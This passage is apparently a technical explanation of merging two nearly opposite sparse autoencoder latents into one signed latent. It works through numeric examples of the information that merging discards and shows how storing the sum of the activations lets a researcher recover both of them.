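If the second latent fires at 6 while the first is silent, it adds (−5.7, 1.9) to the reconstruction. The merged value is −6, which adds (−6, 0) along the first latent's axis, so merging discards the 1.9 in the other coordinate. Suppose a token's score rises by 0.2 for each unit of the first coordinate and by 1 for each unit of the second. The second latent then changes the score by 0.2 × (−5.7) + 1.9 = +0.76, but the merged value gives 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, which has the wrong sign even though the pair looks nearly antipodal.

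An axis halfway between d₁ and −d₂ fits the pair better. Each latent's direction is then 9 degrees from the shared axis, and 16% of its length, or 2.6% of its squared length, lies off that axis. The second figure agrees with the formula (1 + c)/2, which Wieciech and colleagues derived for two features sharing one signed latent. The discarded part is smaller, but it could still matter if a later layer is especially sensitive to it.

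Subtraction also discards information when both latents fire, which can happen because their encoder directions are not exact opposites. If both activations are 1, then v = 0, the same as when neither latent fires, even though together they add (0.05, 0.32) to the reconstruction. Storing the sum a₁ + a₂ alongside v takes one extra number per pair for each token and lets a researcher recover both activations. If both decoder directions are also stored, the researcher can rebuild the original reconstruction exactly.
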